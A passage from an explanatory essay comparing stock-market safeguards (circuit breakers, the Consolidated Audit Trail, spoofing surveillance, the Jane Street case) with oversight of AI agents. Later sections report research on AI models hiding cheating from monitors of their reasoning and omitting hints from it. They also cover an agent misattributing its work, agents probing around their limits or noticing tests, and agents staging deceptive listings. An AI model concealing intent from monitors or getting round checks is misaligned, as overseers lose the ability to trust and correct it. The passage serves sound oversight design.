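The American exchanges are also separate companies, and they solved this problem by adopting the same rule, with the SEC's approval. Each exchange stops its own market when the common signal arrives. AI developers and the main service providers could make a similar agreement. A company that stopped alone would lose customers to competitors that carried on, and the agreement would remove this strong reason not to stop. A regulator would probably have to approve it, both to make it binding and because competitors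 would be agreeing to withdraw their services together.

Companies would also need a common signal to trigger a halt, and choosing one is harder than it was for stocks. The MWCB Working Group preferred the S&P 500 to any single traded product, partly because a temporary shortage of buyers can distort the price of one product. It also wanted a second, independent organisation to calculate the index as a backup. An index of agents' activity should be similarly broad, or one large fleet could stop all the others, as two chipmakers can stop the Korean market. To build it, companies would have to share data they now keep private.

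The threshold would also have to rise as the use of agents grows. The fixed thresholds of 1988 became too sensitive over nine years as share prices rose, and the use of agents may grow much faster. If activity doubled every six months, ordinary activity would reach a threshold set at four times the normal level within a year. Even a well-chosen threshold would be based on how busy agents are, not how much harm they do, so it would be safer to use it to slow agents automatically and let people decide whether to stop them completely.

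The greatest difficulty with halting all agents is the work they would leave undone. Stock markets close every night and weekend, so everyone who relies on them already plans for closures. A company whose agents order medicines or answer emergency calls around the clock may have no such plans. Tomašev and colleagues would exempt essential activity, but most operators would call theirs essential, and the faulty agents might be among those exempted. For most faults it would be better to stop only one version of one model, or only the agents that use one service.

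Any operator that wants an exemption could be required to show first that it can't manage without its agents for a few hours. The only convincing test is to switch them off. The American exchanges and their data systems test market-wide halts four times a year. In 2019, while preparing their first test of reopening on the day after a 20% fall, they discovered that the main exchanges had planned to reopen in different ways.

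## Recording who did what and when

A halt can stop a crash before anybody knows what caused it, but investigators still have to find the cause afterwards. Staff at the SEC and CFTC took almost five months to publish their account of the flash crash of May 2010, partly because no single record showed every order. The SEC had proposed such a record 20 days after the crash. It became the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a database to which brokers and exchanges report whenever an order for American stocks or options is received, passed on, changed, executed or cancelled. The SEC adopted the rule requiring the database in 2012, and the exchanges declared the database complete in July 2024.

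### One order in five logs

Suppose a customer asks Broker A to buy 10,000 shares at up to $50.00. Broker A passes the order to Broker B, which tries three exchanges. Each firm gives the order a name of its own, and a firm that sends it on attaches another identifier for that step:

| Time after 10:00:00 | Event | Identifiers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | Broker A receives the order | A17 |
| 5 ms | Broker A sends it to Broker B | A17, sent as R1 |
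| 6 ms | Broker B receives it | R1, renamed B42 |
| 10 ms | Broker B sends 300 shares to the first exchange, where they trade | B42, sent as R2, renamed X9 |
| 12 ms | Broker B sends 200 shares to the second exchange, where they trade | B42, sent as R3, renamed Y3 |
| 15 ms | Broker B sends the other 9,500 to the third exchange, where they wait | B42, sent as R4, renamed Z5 |
| 900 ms | The customer cancels, and the third exchange removes the 9,500 shares | Z5 |

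Each log looks ordinary on its own. The third exchange's log shows a bid from Broker B that lasted less than a second, which is common. But suppose the customer also has an account with Broker C, and used it to sell 5,000 shares on the first exchange at 500 ms, for a slightly better price because the large bid had made demand look strong. Broker A knows the customer but has no record of the sale, Broker C has no record of the bid, and neither exchange has a record of both.

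Regulators used to piece such episodes together by hand. They could request trading records called "electronic blue sheets" from brokers, but these list only completed trades. In the example, they would show purchases of 500 shares and a sale of 5,000, but not the cancelled 9,500. FINRA and the options exchanges also kept audit trails. The SEC's proposal, *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2010), notes that these recorded different facts in different formats, which made trading across markets hard to follow. Its *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes combining the audit trails as slow and prone to error.

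### How the CAT joins the records

The CAT links the reports into a "daisy chain" (the term in its rules). Broker A reports that it sent A17 as R1, and Broker B reports that it received R1 and renamed it B42, so the CAT can identify A17 and B42 as the same order. It follows R2, R3 and R4 to the exchanges in the same way, then gives the whole chain one identifier.

The order ID must match exactly from one firm's report to the next. If one firm sends an order as AB_0001 and the next reports it as AB001, the two reports can't be linked, as CAT NMS Plan's *For orders received electronically from another CAT Reporter* explains. Each exchange also has its own message format, so the CAT's operators publish a guide to which field goes where, CAT NMS Plan's *Order and Quote Routing Field Mapping Between CAT and Exchanges* (2026). They had to issue a new version in May, when the Texas Stock Exchange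 joined.

Links also make up for inaccurate clocks. Brokers' clocks may differ from official US time by up to 50 milliseconds, while exchanges' clocks must be within 100 microseconds, according to CAT NMS Plan's *What are the CAT clock synchronization standards for CAT Reporters?*. If Broker A's clock is 40 milliseconds fast and Broker B's is 40 milliseconds slow, the order appears to reach Broker B 79 milliseconds before Broker A sent it. The identifier R1 shows which event came first.

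Unrelated orders have no such link, so regulators can only sequence them by clock time. When the SEC was considering the plan, Commissioner Stein warned that with clocks off by 50 milliseconds, regulators could establish the sequence of only 8% of unrelated share trades, Markets Media reported. The exchanges' stricter clock standard reduces this problem, because their machines match the orders. But the records are still weak evidence of which broker knew what first, for instance when a broker may have traded ahead of its own customer.

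Putting the record together takes more than a week. Firms must report a Monday order by 8 a.m. on Tuesday, and the system returns a list of errors by noon. Regulators can see the raw data by 8 a.m. on Wednesday. Firms must send corrections by 8 a.m. on Thursday, and the corrected, linked version is ready by 8 a.m. on the following Tuesday.

### Thirty million wrong records

These checks find broken links and badly formed reports, but a complete report filed on time can still be wrong. In *Expanding Rapid Remediation*, Talib, FINRA's head of surveillance, describes a firm that labelled an institutional customer's account as its own. The mistake put wrong information into about 30 million events. It also affected several of FINRA's surveillance patterns, which use the account type to select orders to examine. A pattern designed to protect customers, for example, could have skipped this customer's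 orders without any sign that something was missing.

FINRA contacted the firm, the firm corrected all the events, and FINRA took no further action. FINRA handles many reporting errors informally like this, because most are accidental and quick correction helps surveillance more than a fine would. The method seems to work well when a reporting duty is new. After firms began reporting trades in foreign government debt in November 2023, FINRA told them about their errors, and Talib reports that alerts fell by 78% within a few months. Firms might have improved with practice anyway, but probably not as quickly.

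### Volume and cost

The plan that the SEC approved in 2016 included an estimate that the CAT would take in 58 billion records a day, or about 14.6 trillion a year. It received 109 trillion events in 2022, 116 trillion in 2023 and 154 trillion in 2024, when the total was more than ten times the estimate. Options account for much of the growth. According to the SEC, the median number of options quotes in a day rose from 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025, because dealers' programs reprice thousands of contracts whenever a share price moves.

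The SEC had estimated that the CAT would cost $55.8 million a year to run, but the exchanges' first budget for 2025 was over $248 million. The exchanges and the SEC then cut the budget in stages, to about $156 million for 2026. The cost per record was still lower than planned. The SEC's estimate came to about $3.80 per million records, and the first 2025 budget came to about $1.60 per million at the previous year's volume. The overrun came from the number of records, which the people paying for the CAT could not control.

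Most of the savings come from storing and processing less data. The exchanges may now delete data after three years, and options dealers' quotes after six months. They estimated that shorter retention would save $23.5–32 million a year and that no longer reprocessing late reports would save $14–19 million, according to National Law Review's *A Leaner CAT for 2026* (2026). Three years is short for a manipulation case, since investigators may need that long to notice a pattern and prove it. Brokers must keep some records for six years, but investigators who relied on those would be going back to separate logs.

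### Taking out the names

The original plan would have put investors' names, addresses, dates of birth and social security numbers in the database. Critics objected to warrantless government surveillance and to the risk that the data would be stolen. The head of the American Securities Association, a trade group, called the CAT "a honeypot of sensitive investor information" (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*). The SEC excused firms from reporting social security numbers and dates of birth in 2020, and Americans' names and addresses in 2025. In January 2026 it made both exemptions permanent and let the exchanges delete the personal data already collected.

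The CAT can still recognise a customer who uses several brokers. Each broker converts the customer's social security number into a code and sends it to a separate, secure part of the system, which converts the code into a customer identifier. The same social security number always produces the same identifier, so the accounts at Brokers A and C in the example would share one. To learn the customer's name, an investigator has to ask one of the brokers. The method is less reliable for foreigners, who may show different identity documents to different brokers and end up with several identifiers.

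This seems a good compromise, because an analyst searching for patterns rarely needs a name. Some brokers want to abolish the customer identifier too, because they think regulators shouldn't be able to follow one person across firms. Others want to keep it, and industry groups warned that without it regulators would send brokers many more requests. The older request system also has privacy problems; according to Katten's *The CAT’s Ninth Life*, critics say it transmits social security numbers without encryption.

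### Who pays and who decides

In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the CAT's funding plan, mainly because the SEC had not justified letting exchanges pass their share of the cost to brokers, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*. The court put its ruling on hold, so the funding continued. In March 2026 the SEC approved a two-year replacement that splits the CAT fee for each trade equally among the exchange, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker. Eight days later, the American Securities Association and others challenged the funding in court again. A separate lawsuit in Texas disputes the SEC's authority to require the CAT at all.

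Brokers also complained that they were paying for a system the exchanges ran. Each exchange has one vote on the governing committee, and FINRA objected that four groups of exchanges, each under common ownership, held 21 of the 27 votes.

The SEC asked for comments on these issues in April 2026. FINRA (2026) defended a consolidated trail as essential to overseeing the market, while SIFMA, the brokers' main trade association, argued for public funding and control in *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*. In August the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, announced an overhaul, which Roland (2026) reported in *US SEC's Consolidated Audit Trail faces overhaul, Atkins says*.

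The formal proposal followed on 20 November. The SEC would own and run the system, Congress would pay for it, and firms would report substantially the same data as now. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports that the public may comment until 25 January 2027 and that brokers' clocks could still be off by 50 milliseconds. SIFMA supports the proposal, according to Traders Magazine's *SIFMA Statement on SEC Proposal to Restructure the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026). The proposal would make one body responsible for both the cost and the usefulness of the data, but the record would depend on Congress funding it each year.

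### Which program made the decision

The CAT assigns identifiers to orders, accounts, customers and firms, but not to algorithms. A firm may run hundreds of algorithms, so an investigator has to ask the firm which one placed an order. American futures records hold a little more. According to CME Group's *New Order*, each order message carries an operator's identifier and an indicator of whether a person entered the order manually.

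Since 2018, EU rules have required exchanges to record which person or algorithm decided to trade and, separately, which person or algorithm carried out the order. If a fund manager decides to buy and an algorithm chooses when and where, the record names the manager in one field and the algorithm in the other. The firm gives each algorithm an identifying code, which must be unique to that set of instructions or trading strategy and may never be reused for another. A regulator can therefore collect everything one algorithm did on several exchanges, but still has to ask the firm what the algorithm was designed to do.

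India's market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India, went further in February 2025 with rules for algorithms that small investors use. The rules took full effect in April 2026. Brokers must register each algorithm with an exchange, which issues an identifier that all of the algorithm's orders must carry. The exchange can then use a kill switch to stop orders with that identifier without stopping any others. People who write their own algorithms have to register them only if they send more than ten orders a second, a threshold set by the exchanges. If customers cannot see how an algorithm works, its provider needs a research analyst's licence and must register the algorithm again whenever its logic changes.

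That last duty would be hard to apply to a program that learns. Its code can stay the same while its behaviour changes a little every day, which is the problem ESMA has raised about small recalibrations.

### Identifiers for AI agents

An agent's actions are harder to trace to its operator than a trading program's. Most online services accept anyone with a valid password, so an agent that uses an employee's account looks like the employee.

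Researchers have proposed ways to tell agents apart. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan and colleagues, 2025) suggests giving each running agent an identifier, linking it to a legally responsible person or company, and attaching certified facts about how the agent behaves. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South and colleagues, 2025) adapts the technical standards behind "sign in with" buttons. The user issues a digital token that names the user, the agent and what the agent may do, and a service can check the token before acting. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology asked for comments on using existing identity standards for agents in companies.

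An agent's identifier has to cover more than a trading algorithm's does. The same model behaves differently with other instructions or tools, so the record must include the operator, the model version, the instruction version, the running copy and the task. If 40 of a company's 1,000 agents start sending wrong invoices, and only those 40 run the newest instructions, staff can find the likely cause in minutes.

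An agent should not write its own identifier. It might copy the identifier wrongly, as in the case of AB_0001, or pass its work off as another agent's, as happened in one of Anthropic's experiments. The gateway that forwards the agent's requests can attach the identifier and sign it with a key the agent cannot read.

Helpers that an agent creates need identifiers too, but no person could register each one, since some may exist for only a few seconds. The gateway can use the daisy chain to name them instead. If agent P1 starts a helper, the gateway issues the name P1.1 along with the helper's credentials and records who asked for it. A helper that P1.1 starts becomes P1.1.1. If P1 starts 20 helpers and each of those starts five more, the operator has 121 agents to account for, but it can trace any action back to P1 and the person who set the task. This works only if agents can't get credentials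 without a name from the gateway.

A public registry could then list operators and their types of agents, while each operator keeps its own records of running copies. India's threshold is a sensible model for deciding who must register, because a similar one would exempt people who run one slow agent at home. But speed alone would be a poor test, since a slow agent that can move large sums or change live software may be more dangerous than a fast one that only reads web pages.

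### Three records of one refund

Suppose a shop's agent should refund a customer $90, and the bank pays out $900. Three organisations hold part of the story:

| Who holds it | What the record has | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | The text the model received and produced, and the model's version | Whether the payment went through |
| Operator (the shop) | The agent's instructions and permissions, and its tool calls | Changes the developer made to the model |
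| Service (the bank) | The payment, the account and the time | Which agent asked for it, and on whose instructions |

If all three records carry the same request identifier, an investigator can use it to match them. If the model produced 90 and the shop's software sent 900, the software is at fault. If the model produced 900, the investigator can look at what it had read. Without a shared identifier, the investigator has to match the records by time and amount, which might work for one refund but not for thousands of similar ones. The CAT similarly requires both the sender and the receiver to report an order, which makes their records easier to compare, although some trading firms want to end the duplicate reporting to save money.

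The content of agents' records would be a bigger obstacle than their volume. In 2024, the CAT received more events every half second, even with each day's trading spread over 24 hours, than OpenAI's mathematical agents sent messages in their whole effort. But a market event is a few short fields, while an agent's step may include a long document, a program or a customer's medical history, which makes agents' records harder to search and much more sensitive.

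For this reason a central database of everything agents do would probably be a mistake. It would hold far more private information than the CAT did at its most intrusive. A better arrangement would leave the full records with the developer, the operator and the service, and give investigators the power to request them. Regulators used separate logs for decades and found them inadequate, so this can work only with rules the older logs lacked: shared identifiers that every service passes on unchanged, a common format, accurate clocks and the same minimum storage period. If the developer deletes its text after 30 days and the customer complains after 60, investigators can't tell from the bank's record where the extra zero came from.

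The logs should also include requests that a gateway refused. In December 2025 the exchanges proposed to stop collecting rejected messages in the CAT because they considered these messages of little use to regulators. The change would save about $0.5 million a year. For agents, refusals may be among the most useful entries, since a series of them can reveal an agent looking for a way around its limits.

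The mistake in FINRA's case of the mislabelled account could also happen with agents. If an operator's system labels a live fleet as a test, every monitor that skips tests will skip the fleet, however complete its logs are. Operators should check such labels against evidence from outside the system, such as whether the agents are making real payments.

### What the record leaves out

The CAT doesn't cover futures, so it could not have tracked the futures sale at the start of the flash crash. It also omits offers that traders call out on exchange floors, and will until at least July 2030. A record of agents would have larger gaps, because people can run downloaded models on their own machines without reporting to anyone.

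The most important thing missing from the CAT is the purpose of an order. In the example, the CAT could show that one customer placed a large bid, sold shares elsewhere while the bid was waiting, and cancelled the bid less than half a second later. The entries would be the same whether the customer meant to mislead other traders or a program was trading both ways for ordinary reasons and cancelled the bid when the price of a related stock fell.

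Agents' records would contain more evidence of purpose, since they include the operator's instructions and often the agent's written reasoning. But the reasoning may not reflect what actually led to the action, and the instructions may not show what the operator wanted. An operator who tells an agent to "reduce the refund bill" may want fewer mistakes or may want it to turn away customers who are owed money, and the log would contain the same instruction in either case.

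## Detecting manipulation in the record

Trading records don't show why someone placed an order, so surveillance programs search them for sequences of orders that honest traders would rarely have reason to place. In the 2022 FINRA podcast episode *Deep Learning*, Susan Tibbs, who led FINRA's work on market manipulation, listed spoofing, layering, wash sales and marking the close among its targets.

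Spoofing is misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. Layering is spoofing at several prices at once, which can make the false demand look as if it came from many traders. In a wash trade, one party deliberately buys from itself, which makes a share look more actively traded than it is. A trader who marks the close buys or sells heavily just before trading ends to move the closing price, because the value of something else they hold depends on it.

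### One spoofing cycle

Suppose a trader wants to sell 500 shares. The best bid is $50.00, but the trader wants $50.03 and offers the shares at that price. A tenth of a second later, the same trader bids for 4,000 shares at $49.99 and another 4,000 at $49.98, with no intention of buying them. The order book changes as follows:

| Price | Before | With the trader's orders |
|---|---|---|
| $50.05 | 900 offered | 900 offered |
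| $50.04 | 600 offered | 600 offered |
| $50.03 | None | 500 offered |
| $50.00 | 500 bid | 500 bid |
| $49.99 | 700 bid | 4,700 bid |
| $49.98 | 800 bid | 4,800 bid |

Many trading programs predict the next price move from the imbalance between the two sides of the book. A simple measure is:

imbalance = (shares bid − shares offered) / (shares bid + shares offered)

With only the real offer added, each side has 2,000 shares and the imbalance is 0. The false bids raise it to (10,000 − 2,000) / 12,000, or about 0.67, which is a sign that the price will rise. A quarter of a second later, another firm's program buys the 500 shares at $50.03. The trader cancels both bids 50 milliseconds after that.

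The trader made $15 more than they would have by selling at $50.00, and a program could repeat the cycle thousands of times. The false bids carried little risk because other bids for 1,200 shares were ahead of them in the queue.

A rule to detect this might raise an alert when one customer meets four conditions:

1. Size: the customer cancels bids for at least five times as many shares as it sells.
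2. Distance: those bids were below the best bid but within five cents of it.
3. Time: the customer cancels them within one second of placing them.
4. Fill on the other side: the customer makes its sale while the bids are waiting.

The trader in the example cancelled bids for 16 times as many shares as it sold, after 0.3 seconds. The same rule with buying and selling reversed covers spoofers who want to buy. The thresholds are illustrative, and a real system would probably require several matches before it raised an alert.

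An honest market maker, a dealer who earns money by quoting prices to buy and sell, can trigger the same alert. Suppose the dealer has sold more shares than it owns and wants to buy some back. It bids for 8,000 shares at the same two prices as the spoofer but offers only 500, at $50.03. Somebody buys the 500. Then index futures fall in Chicago, which makes the dealer's bids too high, so it cancels them and enters new ones at $49.95 and $49.94. Up to the cancellation, its entries could match the spoofer's exactly.

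An analyst can compare a suspected spoofer with a dealer over many cycles. The dealer usually replaces its bids, and some of them trade. The timing of cancellations is probably the best clue. If a customer cancels its large bids within 100 milliseconds after 95% of its sales, but otherwise leaves them for ten seconds, the sales are probably prompting the cancellations. A dealer's cancellations should follow changes in other prices, whether or not it has just sold something. But a careful spoofer can leave some false bids in place for longer and accept an occasional unwanted purchase, which makes its record look more like a dealer's.

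### From fixed rules to learned models

A fixed rule is easy to explain, but a spoofer who learns that the time limit is one second can wait 1.1 seconds. Raising the limit to two seconds would catch this spoofer but also flag a larger number of honest dealers. A distance of five cents may suit a calm market but be far too narrow on a volatile day.

By January 2022, FINRA had replaced 11 of its rule-based patterns with eight deep-learning models. These are neural networks, programs with many adjustable numbers called weights. People label examples as manipulation or ordinary trading, and a training program adjusts the weights until the network's answers for those examples mostly match the labels, so nobody has to write down thresholds for size or time.

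C.K. Chow, who led the data scientists, said they had come to treat detection as image recognition. If a person can see from a chart why some trading is suspicious, a network can learn to recognise the pattern too. In a chart of the example above, a large block of bids would appear just below the price and vanish right after the sale. FINRA's analysts use the same charts to review what the models find.

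The shortage of labelled cases limited the models. FINRA had many examples of some kinds of manipulation but few of others, so its data scientists had to search for more or construct them. Academic researchers have the same problem. *Detecting Multilevel Manipulation from Limit Order Book via Cascaded Contrastive Representation Learning* (Lin and Yang, 2025) inserted artificial spoofing into one day's records for Cisco, Tesla and Intel shares. Its best model found about 95% of the inserted cases, though most of its alerts were wrong. The model might find far fewer real cases, because real spoofers have no reason to behave like the artificial ones. Real labelled cases are also unrepresentative, because they come from manipulators careless enough to be noticed.

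Learned models are also harder to test. An engineer can compare a rule's code with its written description, but a learned model has no such description. FINRA therefore had to develop new tests and keep monitoring the models in use. When FINRA moved the models from older records to the CAT, their output changed, and FINRA had to adjust the models.

People at FINRA review the models' alerts and discuss with the data scientists which examples to add or remove before retraining. When exchanges or other regulators send them a case, they can add it to the examples, whereas before they had to work out which rule to change. Tibbs did not expect FINRA to ever automate retraining. This seems sensible, because if reviewers wrongly dismissed a new kind of spoofing, automatic retraining would teach the model to ignore it.

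FINRA still uses AI for surveillance, but the generative AI tools that Cook describes mostly help staff with documents. One summarises investors' complaints, of which FINRA receives more than 10,000 a year, and about 40% of employees use an internal chat program each week. *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision* (Davis, 2026) reports that agencies elsewhere are using AI to monitor firms' exposures and communications. *Trading desks urged to bolster cross-market surveillance* (Haque, 2026) reports that AI could also help trading firms track abuse across products and venues.

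### A spoofing score in 100 microseconds

Most of this surveillance happens after the trading day. In April 2025, Fabre and Challet presented a model that can score each order as it arrives (*Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*). They tested it on Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange.

The model uses 31 numbers, which describe the gap between the best bid and the best offer and the size, timing and position of recent orders. From these, a small neural network estimates how the price is likely to move in the next second. The model then imagines a trader who wants to sell $100 of bitcoin, and compares that trader's expected cost with and without the new bid:

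expected gain from spoofing = expected cost without the bid − expected cost with it

The calculation includes the risk that somebody will sell to the false bid. A bid close to the best price influences other traders more but is also more likely to trade, so a spoofer has to balance influence against that risk. The model labels an order suspicious if the expected gain is positive and the order is worth at least $4,500.

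Fabre and Challet ran the model on 88 million orders from four days of trading. It took less than 100 microseconds per order. It labelled about 31% of the 8.6 million large orders as suspicious, which is roughly 2.7 million orders, or nearly eight a second.

The score measures whether an order could help a spoofer, not whether the person who placed it is one. The data didn't identify traders, so the researchers couldn't check whether a trader who placed a large bid also had something to sell. They acknowledge that market makers have good reasons to place orders at several prices, and propose the model as a first filter.

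Adding identities would help, but the two most revealing events, the sale and the cancellation, happen after the order arrives, so faster computing cannot supply them earlier. Rejecting every order with a positive score would block almost a third of an exchange's large orders, most of them perhaps honest. The score is more useful for choosing which orders to examine later. *AIMM-X* (Neela, 2026) similarly describes a slower system, based on daily prices, as "triage rather than accusation".

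### The case against Jane Street

In July 2025 the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) accused the American trading firm Jane Street of distorting prices in one market to profit in another. The case concerns the Bank Nifty, an index of 12 bank shares. The National Stock Exchange of India's *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025) reproduces SEBI's interim order.

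The order examines 17 January 2024 in most detail. Trading in the index options that expired that day was worth 353 times the trading in the 12 shares, after adjusting for the options' sensitivity to the index. About 1.6 million people and firms traded the options. Most of them accepted the index level without question, so a firm that moved share prices could profit in the much larger options market.

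According to SEBI, Jane Street bought 43.7 billion rupees' worth of the banks' shares and futures that morning, which supported the index. At the same time, it used options to bet on a fall, a position equivalent to selling 321 billion rupees' worth of the index. From 11:49 it sold what it had bought, which pushed the index down. It lost about 0.6 billion rupees on the shares and futures and made 7.3 billion on the options.

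SEBI alleged that Jane Street followed the same pattern on 14 other days and marked the close on three more. On one of those three, 10 July 2024, the firm sold 28 billion rupees' worth of bank shares and index-related futures in the last hour of trading. It also held a bearish options position equivalent to 442 billion rupees, and the final value of that position depended on average share prices in the last 30 minutes.

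SEBI inferred Jane Street's intent from its trades. It argued that buying and then selling so many shares on the same day made no economic sense except as a way to influence the options. It also calculated how much each trade changed the price from the previous trade, and added up the changes separately for Jane Street and for everyone else. For ICICI Bank on the morning of 17 January, the changes added up to +1,653 rupees for Jane Street's share purchases and −1,659 for everyone else's trades, while the share price fell about 6 rupees, from 994 to 988.

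This measure exaggerates the firm's effect on the price. Suppose a firm buys at 990.10, somebody else sells at 990.00, and they repeat this 1,000 times. The firm's total is +100 rupees, although the price has not risen. The figures are good evidence that Jane Street was buying aggressively, but not of how far it moved the index. SEBI also chose nearly all the days it examined from the 30 on which Jane Street made the most from Bank Nifty options. A stronger test would include days when the firm traded in the same way and lost money.

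Jane Street denies manipulation and has described its trading as ordinary index arbitrage. In 2024 it told SEBI that the trades were to "manage overall delta", or control how much it would gain or lose when the index moved. Arbitrage can't explain the whole position, because an arbitrageur normally buys and sells about equal amounts. The shares and futures would match only 43.7 billion rupees of the options position, which leaves about 277 billion as a bet on a fall. Such a bet isn't manipulation in itself, and a firm that has made one might buy shares to reduce its risk. The hard question is why Jane Street bought the shares and sold them a few hours later.

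Jane Street's lawyer argued that the banks' shares had risen when the firm was selling (Deccan Chronicle, *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court*, 2026). Jane Street also says that two surveillance reports in late 2024, one by the National Stock Exchange and one by a SEBI department, found no evidence of manipulation (Kochuveedan, *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*, 2026). Both reports covered a period that includes 17 January 2024. If Jane Street's account is right, specialists studied many of the same trades and came to opposite conclusions.

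SEBI began investigating in April 2024 in response to press reports, not an alert. The reports covered an American lawsuit in which Jane Street accused a rival of using its secret Indian options strategy. SEBI's interim order came 15 months later and barred Jane Street from trading in India until it deposited 48.4 billion rupees ($503 million), the amount SEBI considered illegal gains. The firm deposited the money and the ban lapsed that month, according to SEBI's *Update on the Jane Street Interim Order* (2025), but the firm had not resumed trading in India by October 2026.

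Jane Street now wants more of the order logs, including details of the other parties to its trades. SEBI called the amount of data requested "absurd" (VCCircle, *Jane Street trying to delay probe, seeking ‘absurd’ amount of data*, 2026) and argued that the firm should explain its trading instead. On 21 October 2026, India's Securities Appellate Tribunal reserved its decision on the request, and SEBI said the case was still at the investigative stage (Business Standard, *Jane Street appeal*, 2026). Almost three years after the trades of January 2024, there is still no final ruling on whether they were manipulative.

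### Harmful patterns among AI agents

Operators can search agents' logs for known bad patterns or for unusual behaviour. A known pattern might be trying one password after another when a service refuses access. Operators have few real examples of such patterns because agents are new. They can stage attacks to create more, but a detector trained on staged attacks may miss real ones, just as Lin and Yang's detector might miss real spoofers.

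A search for unusual behaviour compares each agent with what similar agents normally do, so it needs no examples of harm. It can find new kinds of harm, but it will also flag new kinds of honest work. For example, an accounting agent that reads 20 files a day may read 3,000 when the annual audit begins. Comparing agents with one another also fails if they are copies with the same fault, since the fault then looks normal. The comparison should therefore include earlier versions of the model, or people who did the same job. It makes sense to stop an agent automatically when its behaviour matches a well-tested known pattern, and to send behaviour that is merely unusual to a person.

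Agents could also mislead each other across venues. Suppose a shop's agent lists a $500 camera for $300 on one website, without intending to sell it. A rival's agent matches the price on a second website, where another of the shop's agents buys 50 cameras. The first agent then withdraws its listing. As with orders on separate exchanges, an investigator would need a shared identifier for the shop to connect the listing to the purchase. That identifier would also expose agents that hire each other to build a good reputation, the equivalent of a wash trade.

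Harm can also be spread so thinly across agents that none does anything suspicious. If 500 agents each ask a hospital's booking service for the details of 20 patients, none asks for more than a receptionist might, but together they obtain 10,000 records. A running total for each operator, like the one for spending, would reveal this if one operator ran all the agents. Because they may belong to several operators, the monitor also needs a total for each target, in this case the hospital's records.

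### Reading an agent's reasoning

SEBI had to infer Jane Street's purpose from its trades and a short written explanation. An investigator looking into an AI agent might find a plain statement in its written reasoning that the $300 listing was meant to make a rival cut its price. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested monitoring of written reasoning in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). They used a second model to look for cheating by a model that was learning to write code. The monitor caught much more cheating when it could read the reasoning than when it saw only the actions.

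In the same experiments, when the researchers penalised the model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, it learned to cheat without mentioning it. Developers who want to use a model's reasoning as evidence should therefore avoid training the model to make that reasoning look harmless.

Reasoning can also be incomplete without any such training. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., Anthropic, 2025) reports that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint about the answer to a question, it mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Newer models may differ, but a harmless explanation in the log is weak evidence that an action was harmless. An explicit plan to deceive is stronger evidence of manipulation, especially if the agent then acts on it. In a large fleet, the plan may not be in any one agent's log, because each agent may know only its own task.

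Investigators can also test an agent's purpose by running it again, which they can't do with a human trader. They could give the same version of the model the same instructions and information, but remove the rival's shop from the second website. Because a model's behavior varies from run to run, investigators might do 100 runs with the rival and 100 without it. If the agent lists the camera for $300 in 80 of the runs with the rival and two of the runs without it, the rival's reaction was very probably the reason for the listing.

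This test works only if the operator kept everything the agent read and the developer kept the old model. It also works less well if the agent can tell it is being tested. Even a clear result wouldn't show whether the shop's owner wanted the agent to deceive anybody. For that, investigators would need the owner's instructions and messages, as they would with a trading firm.

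## False alarms and the people who review them

An alert is useful only once somebody decides whether the activity behind it was harmful. In a large market or fleet of agents, most alerts are likely to be false even if the detector is accurate, because nearly all the activity is harmless.

### Why most alerts are wrong

Precision is the share of alerts that turn out to be right. It depends on the base rate, b, which is the share of all activity that is actually bad. It also depends on the detection rate, d, which is the share of bad activity that the detector flags, and on the false-alarm rate, f, which is the share of good activity that it flags:

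precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Suppose a company's agents complete a million sessions a day, where a session is one task from start to finish. One session in 10,000 is bad. The detector flags 90% of the bad sessions and 1% of the good ones:

| | All sessions | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Good | 999,900 | 9,999 | 989,901 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,089 | 989,911 |

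Only 90 of the 10,089 alerts are right, so the precision is about 0.9%. If each alert takes ten minutes to review, the company needs about 210 people reviewing alerts for eight hours a day. If the agents also work at weekends and the reviewers don't, it needs nearly 300.

Catching every bad session would add only ten true alerts and leave precision just under 1%. Reducing false alarms helps far more, but for half the alerts to be right, the detector would have to flag no more than about one good session in 11,000.

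It may be easier to raise the base rate by checking only the riskier sessions. Suppose 50,000 of the sessions involve payments or deletions, and these include 80 of the 100 bad ones. The same detector would then produce 72 true alerts and 499 false ones, a precision of nearly 13%. Twelve people could review them. The company would no longer check the other 20 bad sessions, which is reasonable only if they can't do much harm.

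### A second screen

The company could also put a slower, more careful screen between the detector and the reviewers. If this screen passes on 90% of the bad sessions and 5% of the good ones, the reviewers get 81 true alerts and about 500 false ones. Precision rises to 14%, and the work again needs about 12 people.

This works only if the 5% applies to good sessions that the first screen has already flagged. These sessions look unusually suspicious, so a second screen that relies on the same clues might flag 60% of them too. The reviewers would then get about 6,000 false alerts, and the company would need 127 people. The company gets the full benefit only if the two screens' mistakes on good sessions are unrelated. The best way to ensure this is probably to give the screens different evidence. If the first reads the agent's commands, for example, the second could check the bank's records.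 The company should test the second screen on real alerts from the first, because a test on ordinary sessions would make it look better than it is.

A second screen can't recover the ten bad sessions that the first one missed. Staff who checked 1,000 random unflagged sessions a day would find one bad session about every 99 days. Planting known bad sessions gives a quicker estimate of how many the detector misses, as long as the planted sessions resemble real ones.

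FINRA now does more screening with its own data before it contacts a firm. Its requests for blue sheets, the trading records that brokers supply, fell from about 273,000 in 2022 to 80,000 in 2025, according to a FINRA podcast (2026). Sam Draddy, who runs FINRA's market abuse unit, said investigations that once took six to eight months now take less than half that time. Firms told him they could spend the time saved supervising their own trading. These figures are evidence of less work for everyone, but we can't tell from them whether FINRA misses more misconduct as a result.

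### Velocity Clearing

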